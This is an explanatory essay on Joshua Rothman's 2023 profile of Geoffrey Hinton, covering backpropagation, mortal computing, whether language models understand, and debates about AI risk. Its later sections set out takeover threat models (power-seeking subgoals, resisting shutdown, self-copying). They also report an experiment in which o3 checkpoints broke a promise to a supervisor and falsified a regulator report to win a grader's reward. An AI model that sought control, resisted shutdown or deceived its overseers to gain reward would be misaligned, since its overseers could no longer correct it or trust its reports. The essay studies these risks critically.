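# "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built": Joshua Rothman's 2023 New Yorker profile of Geoffrey Hinton

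## What is the profile, and what does it say about how neural networks learn?

*Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* is Joshua Rothman's profile of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the computer scientists whose work led to today's artificial intelligence. The New Yorker published it online on 13 November 2023, then printed it as "Metamorphosis" in its special AI issue dated 20 November. The magazine summarized the profile on that issue's contents page by saying that the godfather of AI thinks the technology is actually intelligent, and that this scares him.

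Rothman was then the magazine's ideas editor and had worked there since 2012. His article follows a several-day visit to Hinton's cottage on a small island in Georgian Bay, Ontario. Hinton, a British-Canadian then seventy-five, had taught at the University of Toronto for three decades and worked on neural networks while most of his colleagues considered them a curiosity or a waste of time. In 2013 he sold a three-person company to Google and went to work there. He left in the spring of 2023, worried about the harm AI might do, and began to speak in interviews of an "existential threat", meaning that AI might become smarter than people and take control or destroy human civilization. His departure was headline news, as Paul Taylor noted that May in *T for Transformer*, published in the London Review of Books.

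A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons, that learns from examples. Each connection has a weight, a number giving its strength, and the network learns by changing these weights. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a WNYC Studios interview with Rothman for the magazine's radio programme, Hinton said the brain works in much the same way. A neuron attaches a strength to each incoming "ping" from other neurons, and if the pings add up to enough, it goes ping itself. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that have learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word.

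Rothman told Chip Scanlan, who annotated the article for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard, that to him the piece centres on whether artificial intelligence is a real kind of intelligence. Hinton's answer depends on what happens inside a network as it learns, and most of the profile's technical material is about that process.

### Backpropagation

Networks today learn almost entirely by backpropagation, or "backprop", a method that works backwards from a network's error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Rothman explains it by describing a Kafkaesque court. A jury at the top of the network reaches a verdict, and a judge tells the jurors it is wrong. They find that three of them did the most to mislead the group. Those three trace their mistakes to parents, teachers and pundits, who in turn ask who misinformed them, and the blame passes down through the layers. Before the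 next case, everyone learns to listen a little less to bad influences and a little more to good ones.

The image gets the direction and proportions right, since whoever did more of the misleading gets more of the blame. It is less accurate in singling out three culprits, because in a real network every weight is assigned a number. That number, which can be positive or negative, is the derivative of the error with respect to the weight. It measures how fast the error would change if that weight alone changed slightly. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives together efficiently.

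*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short paper in *Nature*, described the calculation as two passes through the network.

In the forward pass, an example goes in at the bottom. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units below it by the weights on the connections, adds up the results and puts the sum through a smooth S-shaped function, which gives its own output. Layer by layer this leads to an output y at the top. The example comes with a desired output d, and the error is

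E = ½(y − d)²

with a sum over all output units and all examples if there are several. Squaring makes every miss count as positive and makes large misses count for more. The ½ is there only for tidiness, because it cancels in the next step.

The backward pass starts from the derivative of E with respect to the output, which is simply y − d. From there the chain rule of calculus does the rest: if A affects B and B affects C, the effect of A on C is the product of the two effects. The derivative for a weight is the derivative for the total input of the unit it feeds, times the output of the unit it comes from. To carry on to the layer below, one takes a unit there, multiplies each weight leading out of it by the derivative at the other end, and adds up the products. The same step then serves for the layer beneath. Once every weight has its derivative, each one changes by

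Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the error go down.

A network with two weights can show how this works. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a single hidden unit (a unit that is neither input nor output), then through a weight of 0.8 to the output. To keep the arithmetic simple, both units are linear, meaning they pass on their input unchanged. The hidden unit then has the value 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the target is 1, the error is ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18.

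Going backwards, the derivative at the output is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The second weight carried a signal of 0.5, so its derivative is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. The hidden unit affects the output through a weight of 0.8, so its share of the blame is −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48, and since the input was 1, the derivative for the first weight is also −0.48. With ε = 0.1 the changes are:

| | Before | Derivative of the error | After one step |
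|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | −0.48 | 0.548 |
| Second weight | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.83 |
| Output | 0.4 | −0.6 | about 0.455 |
| Error | 0.18 | | about 0.149 |

A second round brings the error down to about 0.12, and further rounds bring it closer to zero. The procedure is the same for the S-shaped units of 1986, except that each unit has one more factor, the slope of the curve, which equals y(1 − y).

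One could get the same derivatives by nudging one weight, running the network again, measuring how the error changes, and repeating this for every other weight. A network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for a single correction. The backward pass computes all the derivatives with roughly as much computation as a few forward passes, and this efficiency makes large networks possible.

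Rothman stresses that backpropagation needs someone to tell the network when it is wrong and by how much, so it requires many labelled examples, which were hard to come by. Large language models mostly avoid this problem because they learn to predict the next word in text from the Internet, and the text already contains the right answer. Their builders use a different formula for the error, one suited to probabilities, but they still use the chain rule to trace the error back through the layers.

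### What the hidden units learned

The Nature paper mattered because of what the hidden units came to represent; the algorithm by itself would not have impressed many people in 1986. Nobody specifies in advance what a hidden unit should represent, so the learning procedure has to determine it.

One of the paper's examples is a network that detects whether a row of six ones and zeros is symmetrical about its middle. No single input gives any evidence of symmetry, so adding up evidence from individual inputs cannot solve the problem. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, the network had learned to do it with only two hidden units. Inputs at equal distances from the middle had weights of the same size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left both hidden units off. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so only a symmetrical pattern could cancel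 out.

The family-tree experiment bears more directly on Hinton's later views. Rumelhart and colleagues drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with a total of 24 people. They turned the trees into 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer", using 12 relationships such as father, niece and aunt. The network received the first person and the relationship and had to produce the second person. It had one input unit for each person and one for each relationship, so nothing in the input showed that Colin was English, or young, or anyone's nephew. The 24 person units fed into just six hidden units, so the network could not use a separate hidden unit for each person.

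The researchers trained the network on 100 of the facts, for 1,500 sweeps, and it then got the other four right. Four facts are a very small test, and the weights, which the researchers printed and read, are better evidence. One of the six hidden units mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family, though the researchers had not specified either category. Most of the units ignored nationality, so the network represented an English person and the Italian in the same position almost identically, and what it had learned about one family carried over to the other.

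Rothman leaves out this experiment and explains the same idea with chimpanzees and gorillas. The mind might represent the two animals with mostly the same features, so someone who hears that chimpanzees like onions will guess that gorillas do too. He also reports the paper's conclusion that such a system can develop "appropriate internal representations", and adds his own gloss that the network knows, and uses its knowledge. That is a generous description of a network that learned family trees with 24 people. But Hinton makes the same argument on a far larger scale when he argues that a program has to understand a text to predict its next word, and the small network is the clearest illustration of what he means.

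### The method Hinton preferred

Hinton does not much like backpropagation. "It's so unsatisfying intellectually," he told Rothman, adding that unfortunately it just works better than the Boltzmann machine, a network with built-in randomness that he and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics mainly for his work on the Boltzmann machine.

Rothman explains the Boltzmann machine with a comparison he got from Hinton, to the Identi-Kit, a set of noses, eyebrows and ears that police combine to make a suspect's face. A Boltzmann machine has to design the features as well as combine them, and its first features look like television snow. It learns in two phases. While "awake", it is shown real faces and adjusts its features to fit them better. While "asleep", it generates its own faces and adjusts the features to fit those worse. The network changes the weight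 between two connected units in proportion to the difference between how often they are on together when it has real data and when it runs freely. It learns without being given right answers or sending an error signal backwards. Each connection needs information only from the two units it joins, and a synapse in a brain is in roughly the same position.

This is why Hinton hoped that brains worked something like this. "If I was God, I'd make it true," he said. But learning was very slow, and got worse as the networks grew, because the rule uses the difference between two estimates from random samples, which is noisier than either estimate. Yann LeCun, a former collaborator of Hinton's who ran AI research at Meta when Rothman spoke to him, never shared Hinton's enthusiasm. He thought the Boltzmann machine was ugly because of its randomness and backpropagation was "super clean".

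In the profile, Hinton works on both methods at once, and he, Rumelhart and Williams suspect that backpropagation has untapped potential. In an interview from the 1990s, Hinton recalled being more doubtful. When Rumelhart first told him about the method in 1982, he replied that it would not work, because hidden units that started out identical would all receive the same corrections and stay identical. He then objected that it would get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights from which every small change makes things worse although a much better setting exists elsewhere. He came back to it only after more than a year of trying to make Boltzmann machines work well. The Nature paper addresses both objections. The researchers started from small random weights, so the units differed from the outset, and they reported that the network very rarely got stuck in minima much worse than the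 best one.

They also wrote that the procedure "in its current form" was not a plausible model of learning in brains, and that it was worth looking for more plausible ones. Rothman quotes this slightly inaccurately, writing that the three scientists considered backpropagation, "like the Boltzmann Machine", implausible as a model of the brain. Their paper never mentions the Boltzmann machine, and the comparison seems inconsistent with Rothman's own report that Hinton hoped the brain learned the way a Boltzmann machine does. Rothman's explanation is that a brain cannot rewind the tape to audit its past performance. This is a fair summary of a common objection, but it is not in the paper either.

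Hinton spent much of his career looking for the brain's learning method. He ended up with a method that he thought the brain did not use, and that worked better than the one he had hoped to find.

### Who invented it?

Rothman writes that a few researchers had explored backpropagation since the 1960s, but he doesn't name them. People have long argued over who deserves credit for that early work.

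Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) makes the fullest case for the early researchers. In 1960 Henry Kelley described a precursor of backpropagation in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket towards a goal, and Stuart Dreyfus and Arthur Bryson developed it over the next few years. Their methods passed derivatives back from each stage of a process to the one before. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general and efficient version in 1970, in a master's thesis written in Finnish. He was studying how rounding errors accumulate in long computations, not neural networks. Paul Werbos, who did have neural networks in mind, had worked out a version by the early 1970s. He used it in his 1974 Harvard thesis to fit a forecasting model, and in 1982 proposed it in print as a way to train neural networks. Rumelhart arrived at it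 the same year without knowing of any of this work. The Nature paper credits David Parker and LeCun with finding variants independently.

Linnainmaa has the best claim to the algorithm, and Werbos to the idea of using it on neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that the algorithm produces useful features in hidden units, and after that people adopted it.

In April 2020 Schmidhuber, who directed the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, attacked the Honda Prize for, among other things, honouring Hinton as the inventor of backpropagation. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation*, his critique ran to 6,300 words and listed six attributions that he called false or misleading. He also complained that Hinton's best-known publications left out essential earlier work. Hinton answered on Reddit: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He wrote that Rumelhart had invented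 it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he, Rumelhart and their co-author had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he said this made it popular. He said press reports that called him the inventor were completely wrong.

Schmidhuber is right about the missing citations. The Nature paper has four references and cites neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. He is hardly a neutral historian, since much of his account argues that his own laboratory's work came first. But he and Hinton agree on what happened in 1986. Schmidhuber writes that the experiments by Rumelhart and colleagues demonstrated useful internal representations in hidden layers, which is very nearly Hinton's claim.

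Rothman does not repeat the mistake that Hinton complained of. His sentence about the 1960s is correct, but it leaves out the names. A reader meets Hinton, his co-authors and his friends, and could easily think they were the only people working on the problem.

### AlexNet and the Turing Award

For a long time after 1986, backpropagation produced modest results, mainly because computers were slow and labelled data was scarce. Hinton told Rothman that if he had started a program on a fast research computer in 1985 and left it running until 2023, the best AI systems of 2023 would have needed less than a second to catch up. Thirty-eight years is about 1.2 billion seconds, so this implies a speed-up of more than a billion times.

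In the profile, the turning point comes in 2012, when Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever produced AlexNet, a network with eight layers. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people had sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. An annual competition used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, and counted an answer as wrong if the right label was missing from the program's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, before a neural network had won, and 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012. Schmidhuber would put the turning point a year earlier, when DanNet, a similar network from his laboratory, began to win contests in reading Chinese handwriting and recognising traffic signs. Those tasks were narrower than sorting photographs into the ImageNet competition's 1,000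 categories, and it was AlexNet's result that led to the sale to Google.

Rothman then writes, incorrectly, that AlexNet "was eventually able to recognize objects from ImageNet with human-level accuracy". The human figure comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014), which reports how people did on the same test. A well-trained annotator got 5.1% wrong, less than a third of AlexNet's error rate. A second annotator, tested on a smaller sample, got about 12% wrong, which is still better than AlexNet.

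Later networks did beat the human error rate. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits this to ResNet, which won the 2015 competition with an error of 3.57%, but a network described in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had already reached 4.94% in February 2015. Its designers warned that this did not mean machines saw better than people in general, since many of the human errors came from failing to tell apart 120 breeds of dog or forgetting that a category existed. Rothman's "eventually" may be meant to cover these later networks. If so, his sentence credits one network with the results of three years of work by several other teams.

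Rothman's other mistake is the date of Hinton's Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Hinton's third wife, Jackie, died in April 2018, and Rothman continues: "That June, Hinton, Bengio, and LeCun won the Turing Award". ACM (2019), the association that gives the award, announced it on 27 March 2019. The mistake is understandable, because this was officially the 2018 award and, according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, it was due to be presented at a banquet on 15 June 2019. The error doesn't affect the profile's technical content, but it changes the story. In the profile, Hinton wins the greatest honour of his career up to then two months after his wife's death, but he actually heard of it almost a year after she died. As of 2025, the only correction The New Yorker had printed beneath the online article concerned the way Hinton cuts down a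 tree, not this date.

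## Why did Hinton come to think digital intelligence may surpass ours?

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that the brain was the better machine and that computers would get smarter by becoming more like it. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes him saying on the Big Technology Podcast that he suddenly realized digital systems had "this thing that's much better than our brains". He meant the way they share what they learn. By then he had spent several years working on computers that could not have shared their learning this way.

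### Mortal computing

Rothman traces the idea behind those computers to Hinton's student days at Cambridge. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out to him that different thoughts must reflect different physical arrangements in the brain, whereas a computer's software is independent of its hardware. In his last few years at Google, Hinton tried to build AI that was like the brain in this respect.

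A digital computer stores each weight as a number, fetches it from memory and multiplies it using many transistors. Hinton wanted chips that stored each weight as the conductance of a component, which measures how easily current flows through it. If the incoming signal is a voltage V and the conductance is G, Ohm's law gives a current I = GV, so the component itself does the multiplication. Currents that meet on a wire add up, so the circuit computes the weighted sum that every unit in a neural network needs, using very little energy. The chip learns by changing its conductances.

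Hinton told Rothman that "you would go from using a megawatt to thirty watts", which would cut power use by a factor of more than 30,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, since a data centre serves millions of people and a brain serves one. Still, saving energy is the usual reason for wanting chips that learn to use their own quirks. *Mortal Computation* (2023) also predicts cheaper hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a lecture from that November, Hinton (2023) explains that this is because digital computers need precise fabrication and these chips do not.

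Those quirks also prevent anyone from copying the weights. Each chip learns to work with its own irregular components, and the same settings on another chip would give different results. Hinton called this "mortal computing", because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Every new machine would have to learn for itself, or "go to school", as he put it. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes the same difficulty in current devices, where engineers cannot set conductances exactly, the devices differ from one another, and the weights may drift afterwards.

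Such a machine also needs a different way to learn. Backpropagation requires exact knowledge of what each unit did on the forward pass, so it computes the wrong derivatives on a chip full of unmeasured irregularities. In December 2022, Hinton published one alternative, the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network receives real data in one pass and false data in the other, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data. This resembles the waking and sleeping phases of the Boltzmann machine. No layer needs a description of the hardware above it.

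Learning procedures for analog hardware did not work well enough. Hinton conceded in his 2023 abstract that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) likewise finds that many brain-inspired methods are not necessarily competitive with backpropagation on digital machines, though they might do well on specialized chips. Even the energy saving is hard to achieve in practice. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, converting signals from analog to digital can take more energy and space than the analog computation itself.

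Hinton's public views changed within a few months. He left Google at the end of April 2023, and by 4 May Hamilton was reporting his "serious second thoughts" in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (2023). On 25 May he lectured on "Two Paths to Intelligence", the digital and the mortal (*Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2023). He later gave a plainer reason for leaving Google than the one in the profile, telling an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh in June 2024 that he left because he was old and that he used the opportunity to warn people.

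### Ten thousand copies

Suppose a company makes K identical copies of a network and gives each of them different data. Each copy k works out how it would change a weight w to reduce its own error, which is the step from the previous section, Δwₖ = −ε ∂Eₖ/∂w. The copies then exchange these changes, and all of them apply the average:

w (new) = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_K) / K

If three copies have a weight of 0.50 and compute changes of +0.04, +0.01 and −0.02, the average is +0.01 and all three now have 0.51. The same happens to every other weight. Because the average of the derivatives is the derivative of the average error, this is exactly the step that a single network would have taken after processing all the data. Each copy therefore learns even from data it has not processed. If the copies train separately for a long time before averaging, their weights drift apart and the result is less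 reliable. Developers already train large models in roughly this way, and Hinton thinks this sharing explains why chatbots have thousands of times more knowledge than any one person.

People have to use language instead. Hinton told Rothman in the WNYC Studios interview that "my brain's wired differently from your brain", so a list of one person's synapse strengths would be no use to another.

Digital copies of a model can share what they learn much faster than people can. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they share. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter, so a sentence of a hundred letters carries about a hundred bits, and a trillion bits would be ten billion sentences. Someone who spoke one sentence every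 five seconds, without sleeping, would need nearly 1,600 years to say them all.

Hinton's own figure is lower. The abstract for his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol describes digital networks as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". But the number of bits exchanged is a poor measure of how much the copies learn. If every copy had read the same page, they would still exchange a trillion bits but learn nothing from one another.

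The method also works only between copies of the same network. In the family-tree experiment, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. If a second network started from different random weights, a different unit might make that distinction. Averaging the two networks would then mix nationality with generation or branch of the family, and probably spoil what both had learned. Rothman omits this condition on the radio when he explains that what one AI learns "can be uploaded into another AI". Hinton's example in the same programme is 10,000 copies of one network.

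A company can make as many copies of a digital model as it can pay for, but they all share the same mistakes. Rothman sees an advantage for biology here. Because a brain can run on oatmeal, the world can support billions of brains, all different.

### Distillation

Knowledge can still pass between networks that differ, though more slowly, through distillation, which means training one network on another's full range of answers and their probabilities. Hinton originally wanted it for moving knowledge from a large network to one small enough for a phone. He explained it to Rothman by imagining an art teacher who says not only that a slide shows a Titian, as an ordinary teacher would, but also that it is a peculiar one because parts of it are quite like a Raphael.

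The first teacher gives Titian a probability of 1 and every other painter 0. The second might give Titian 0.9, Raphael 0.09 and William Blake almost nothing, so the pupil learns from one picture that Titian can resemble Raphael and that neither is much like Blake. With a thousand possible painters, a name alone carries at most about ten bits of information, while the full list of probabilities can carry far more.

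The profile introduces distillation long before mortal computing and never connects the two, but Hinton's 2023 abstract does. An old analog computer could pass on its knowledge only by distillation, getting a younger one to mimic its outputs, and he calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". Digital networks can also distil their knowledge into other systems, but they can share it with their own copies by averaging weights.

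### Does predicting words require understanding?

Hinton's argument needs a second premise, that large language models understand what they have read. Storing more than any one person knows is not enough to surpass human intelligence, since a library does that too.

Sceptics call these models glorified autocomplete. Hinton accepts the word "autocomplete" but argues that training a system to predict the next word better forces it to understand. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview, he describes a crude predictor that looks up "fish and" in a big table of phrases and finds "chips". That method is good enough for stock phrases. But when the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, he says, a system has to understand the question to predict that word well.

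Hinton sees the family-tree network as an early language model, and his University of Bristol abstract calls it a tiny one. That description is reasonable because completing "Colin has-aunt" with "Jennifer" is predicting the next word.

Hinton's argument works well against the idea that language models rely on a table of phrases. It is weaker evidence of how much today's models understand, because they predict imperfectly and can reduce their error a good deal by learning grammar, style and common answers. Hinton says understanding is "the only way" to predict really well, but he doesn't prove it.

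Much also depends on what "understand" means. If it means forming internal features that give right answers in new cases, then the family-tree weights are direct evidence of it on a very small scale, and anyone can test larger models for it. The sceptics in the profile use a different standard, objecting that a network learns from information about a world it doesn't really inhabit. Hinton answers that our bodies are made from bits of the animals we eat, but describing us that way would be very misleading. Likewise, a system made from text need not be merely text. The comparison doesn't settle whether a model that has only read about the world is missing something important.

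He also thinks the critics have raised their standards. He told the University of Edinburgh interviewer that when he was a student there in the early 1970s, AI researchers took it as proof that a program understood if it could follow an instruction to move a block into a box in a simulation. Now people dismiss far more capable networks as using mere statistical correlations, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding". He has a point, though the researchers of the 1970s may have set the standard too low.

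The profile's main example is a joke that Hinton tested on ChatGPT. When Fox News asked him for an interview, he wrote the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron", then asked ChatGPT to explain it. Its first explanation was that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", and was astonished when ChatGPT answered that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

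The first answer is weak evidence because jokes that call some institution an oxymoron are common, and ChatGPT's training data probably included many of them. The second is better evidence because it connects a space, a drug and a television channel in a way that is less likely to have appeared in that data. But ChatGPT gave it only after Hinton had pointed to the space, and it is one exchange with one program. It shows that ChatGPT could make an unusual connection with some help, but not how often.

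Hinton sees even the models' made-up answers as evidence that they resemble human memory. People say that chatbots "hallucinate" when they make up plausible answers. He prefers "confabulate", the term for filling gaps in memory with invented material, because a hallucination is a false sensory experience. His example is John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, who described conversations about Watergate before he knew that they had been taped. Dean got details wrong and mixed up who had said what, but "the gist of it was all right". Hinton thinks that human memory also has no stored recording to play back and instead reconstructs events from connection strengths, sometimes correctly.

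The comparison is a reply to the claim that one made-up answer proves a model understands nothing, because the same test would show that Dean understood nothing. It does not establish that models and people make things up in the same way. Dean was describing real meetings that he had attended, whereas chatbots have invented whole court cases, so there was no real event whose gist they could get right.

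### Children, cars and cats

Hinton accepts the most serious objection to his comparison, which is that people learn from far less data than language models do. He told Mounk that the largest models have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples to learn from. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections and lives for about two billion seconds, or some 50,000 connections for every second of life. Backpropagation is good at storing a great deal of experience in relatively few connections. Because the brain has many connections and little experience, Hinton thinks it may use a different algorithm.

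Because copies of a model can share what they learn, ten thousand of them can together learn more than a person could, even though each learns slowly. But they need enough different data to divide among them, so for a rare disease with twenty recorded patients, most of the copies would have no data of their own.

Hinton replies that a system can make its own data. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess and Go program, has a neural network that both judges positions and suggests moves. The program plays against itself, follows the suggested moves to see where they lead, and corrects the network when a promising move turns out badly. Hinton expects language models to correct themselves in the same way, by using reasoning to find beliefs that contradict each other. This works best where results can be checked, as they can be with the rules in chess and with a proof in mathematics, and AI systems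 now find proofs that mathematicians had missed. A historian's judgment or a doctor's bedside manner is harder to check.

Brains also have the advantage of learning continuously, which the profile mentions in passing. Developers have usually trained a chatbot, released it and left its weights unchanged until the next version. Such a chatbot can use information from a conversation or saved notes, but the other copies learn nothing from it. The averaging Hinton describes therefore applies to training more than to everyday use, although a company can train the next version on records of that use.

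Yann LeCun objects in the profile that AI lags far behind people and animals in dealing with the physical world. He told Rothman that any teenager can learn to drive in twenty hours, and any cat can jump across the furniture to the top of some shelves. He said no AI system came close except self-driving cars, which needed maps of whole cities, hundreds of engineers and "hundreds of thousands of hours of training".

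Researchers have trained four-legged robots in simulation to climb boxes and jump gaps, which weakens the cat example, though a cat can do this in an unfamiliar room without special training. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which shows that machines can drive, but LeCun had already allowed for that and was complaining about how much it took to get them to do it.

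Even there, the twenty-hour figure is misleading, because by sixteen a teenager has spent about 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. That is still less than the training LeCun describes, but the gap is no longer thousands to one. A company can also copy the trained network into every compatible car it owns, whereas each new teenager has to start learning from birth.

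## Why does Hinton fear AI will take control, and what do others answer?

Digital intelligence could surpass human intelligence without harming anyone, but Hinton has two reasons for fearing that it will cause harm. In the WNYC Studios interview, he called them "very distinct" and said they have quite different solutions.

One of Hinton's fears is that people will misuse AI. His example is Vladimir Putin giving an autonomous weapon the goal of killing Ukrainians. The weapon would be doing what its owner wanted, so research on making AI more obedient would not help, and might make the weapon work better. Hinton thinks governments should outlaw autonomous weapons, though the US military is among those developing them.

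Hinton also fears that AI systems will try to take control themselves, even if nobody with bad intentions is involved. A law alone could not prevent this. Rothman asked him about a law against making an AI that can go wrong, and Hinton agreed that nobody would yet know how to obey it.

### The subgoal argument

When Rothman asked why the systems would decide to take over, Hinton first repeated a senior European Commission official's answer: people have made such a mess of things, so why wouldn't they? (The transcript has "such massive things", which is almost certainly a mishearing.) His serious answer, put together from the profile and the radio interview, runs as follows:

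1. To be effective, a system has to create its own subgoals, meaning goals it adopts because they help with the one people gave it. Someone who wants to fly home to the US must first get to an airport.
2. One subgoal helps with almost any goal, and that is to get more control.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system will realize this, and will see that people who interfere are in its way.
4. Keeping the system away from levers and buttons will not help, because it can persuade people to act for it.
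5. Nobody knows how to give a system goals that make it useful and also ensure that it never wants to take over.

On the fourth point, Hinton told Rothman that control does not have to be physical, and gave the example of Donald Trump, who could "invade the Capitol, with words". The fifth point is the "alignment problem". On whether a machine can have goals, Hinton pointed to chess computers, which have no ego that thinks about winning but try to win because their designers wired them to.

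Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made much the same argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), also using chess as the example. He predicted that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that systems with very different final goals would adopt some of the same means, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. Hinton calls himself a latecomer to these risks. He mainly adds urgency, because he thinks that systems able to share their weights could soon be intelligent enough for the third premise to apply.

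The second premise is less obvious than it looks, because control usually costs something. A traveller would reach the airport faster on a private motorway, but nobody builds one to catch a flight. Suppose an AI system cares only about finishing a task and has a 90% chance of doing so by ordinary means. If nobody could interrupt it, the chance would be 99%. An attempt to get that much control succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, people shut the system down and the task fails too. The attempt is worthwhile only if

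0.99 × p > 0.90

so p must be above about 91%. A weak system would do better to get on with its work, whereas one that was almost certain to win would have a reason to try. Intelligence matters to the argument for this reason, and good behaviour by weak systems is therefore limited evidence about strong ones.

The example also assumes that the system has no goal except the task and keeps pursuing it whatever happens. Control would be of little use to a program that answers one question and stops. In 2023 Rothman could write that AI systems reason "only when prompted", but companies now sell agents, which work on a task for hours or days.

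### Testosterone, spiders and ants

LeCun told Rothman that intelligent systems will not necessarily want to dominate, because the desire to dominate "has to do with testosterone" and has nothing to do with intelligence. He also said it will be relatively easy to design AI systems whose objectives align with ours.

The first reply works against the view that intelligence itself produces ambition, but Hinton doesn't hold that view. Neither did Bostrom, who argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Field (2026), in *Sock puppets*, quotes Hinton saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, which is close to LeCun's premise. LeCun infers from it that a clever machine need not want power, while Hinton infers that it need not want anything people would approve of. In the subgoal argument, a system seeks control as a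 means to its goal, so it doesn't need to want power for its own sake.

Rothman responds in the profile with examples from the animals around Hinton's cottage. The spiders did not want to dominate, but their webs covered the windows. Ant colonies don't "want" anything either, and they still find food, cross rivers and kill competitors in vast numbers. Rothman told Scanlan that the spiderwebs turned out to be a metaphor for how AI might grow to cover the world.

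Spiders and ants show that something can expand without wanting to dominate. But they expand because natural selection favoured ancestors that did, over many millions of years, and nobody has bred AI systems to spread. Hinton's argument is also different because it depends on a machine working out that control would be useful, which ants don't do. Rothman concludes only that either man could be right.

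LeCun's second reply matters more, because if aligned objectives are easy to design, the fifth premise is false and the others give little cause for fear, even if they are true. He gave no details in the profile, but elsewhere he has proposed a new kind of machine with objectives and limits built into its architecture. That may work, but it is little reassurance about large language models, whose builders have to find out after training what the models have learned to pursue.

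### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different part of the argument, its treatment of intelligence as if it were power. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that a system mostly gets power when people connect it to things and let it act, and they expect organizations to do this slowly, over decades. Before a company trusts a system with anything important, the system has to work well on less important tasks, and one that pursued its goals in absurd or dangerous ways would tend to fail at that stage. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, though an important one. They would put many of the defences outside the model, by limiting what it can access, monitoring it and keeping ways to shut it down.

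This argument is strong because it doesn't assume AI will stay stupid, and because it describes how people have handled other dangerous technologies. But it does assume that people will continue to decide what a system can access, and that its behaviour in minor jobs is a fair guide to its behaviour in major ones. Hinton doubts both assumptions, and in 2023 there was little evidence about either.

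### What AI systems have turned out to pursue

The most careful experiment so far is about reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's attempts and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

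Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these demands. None of the documents described an AI acting on this information, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

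Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its programming task only by breaking that promise. The researchers ran the test about 300 times in each condition.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
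| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise were nearly 70 times higher under the first belief than under the second, while the early version's were about twice as high. The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the change came almost entirely from learning that the grader valued honesty. What the leadership wanted had much less effect. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator.

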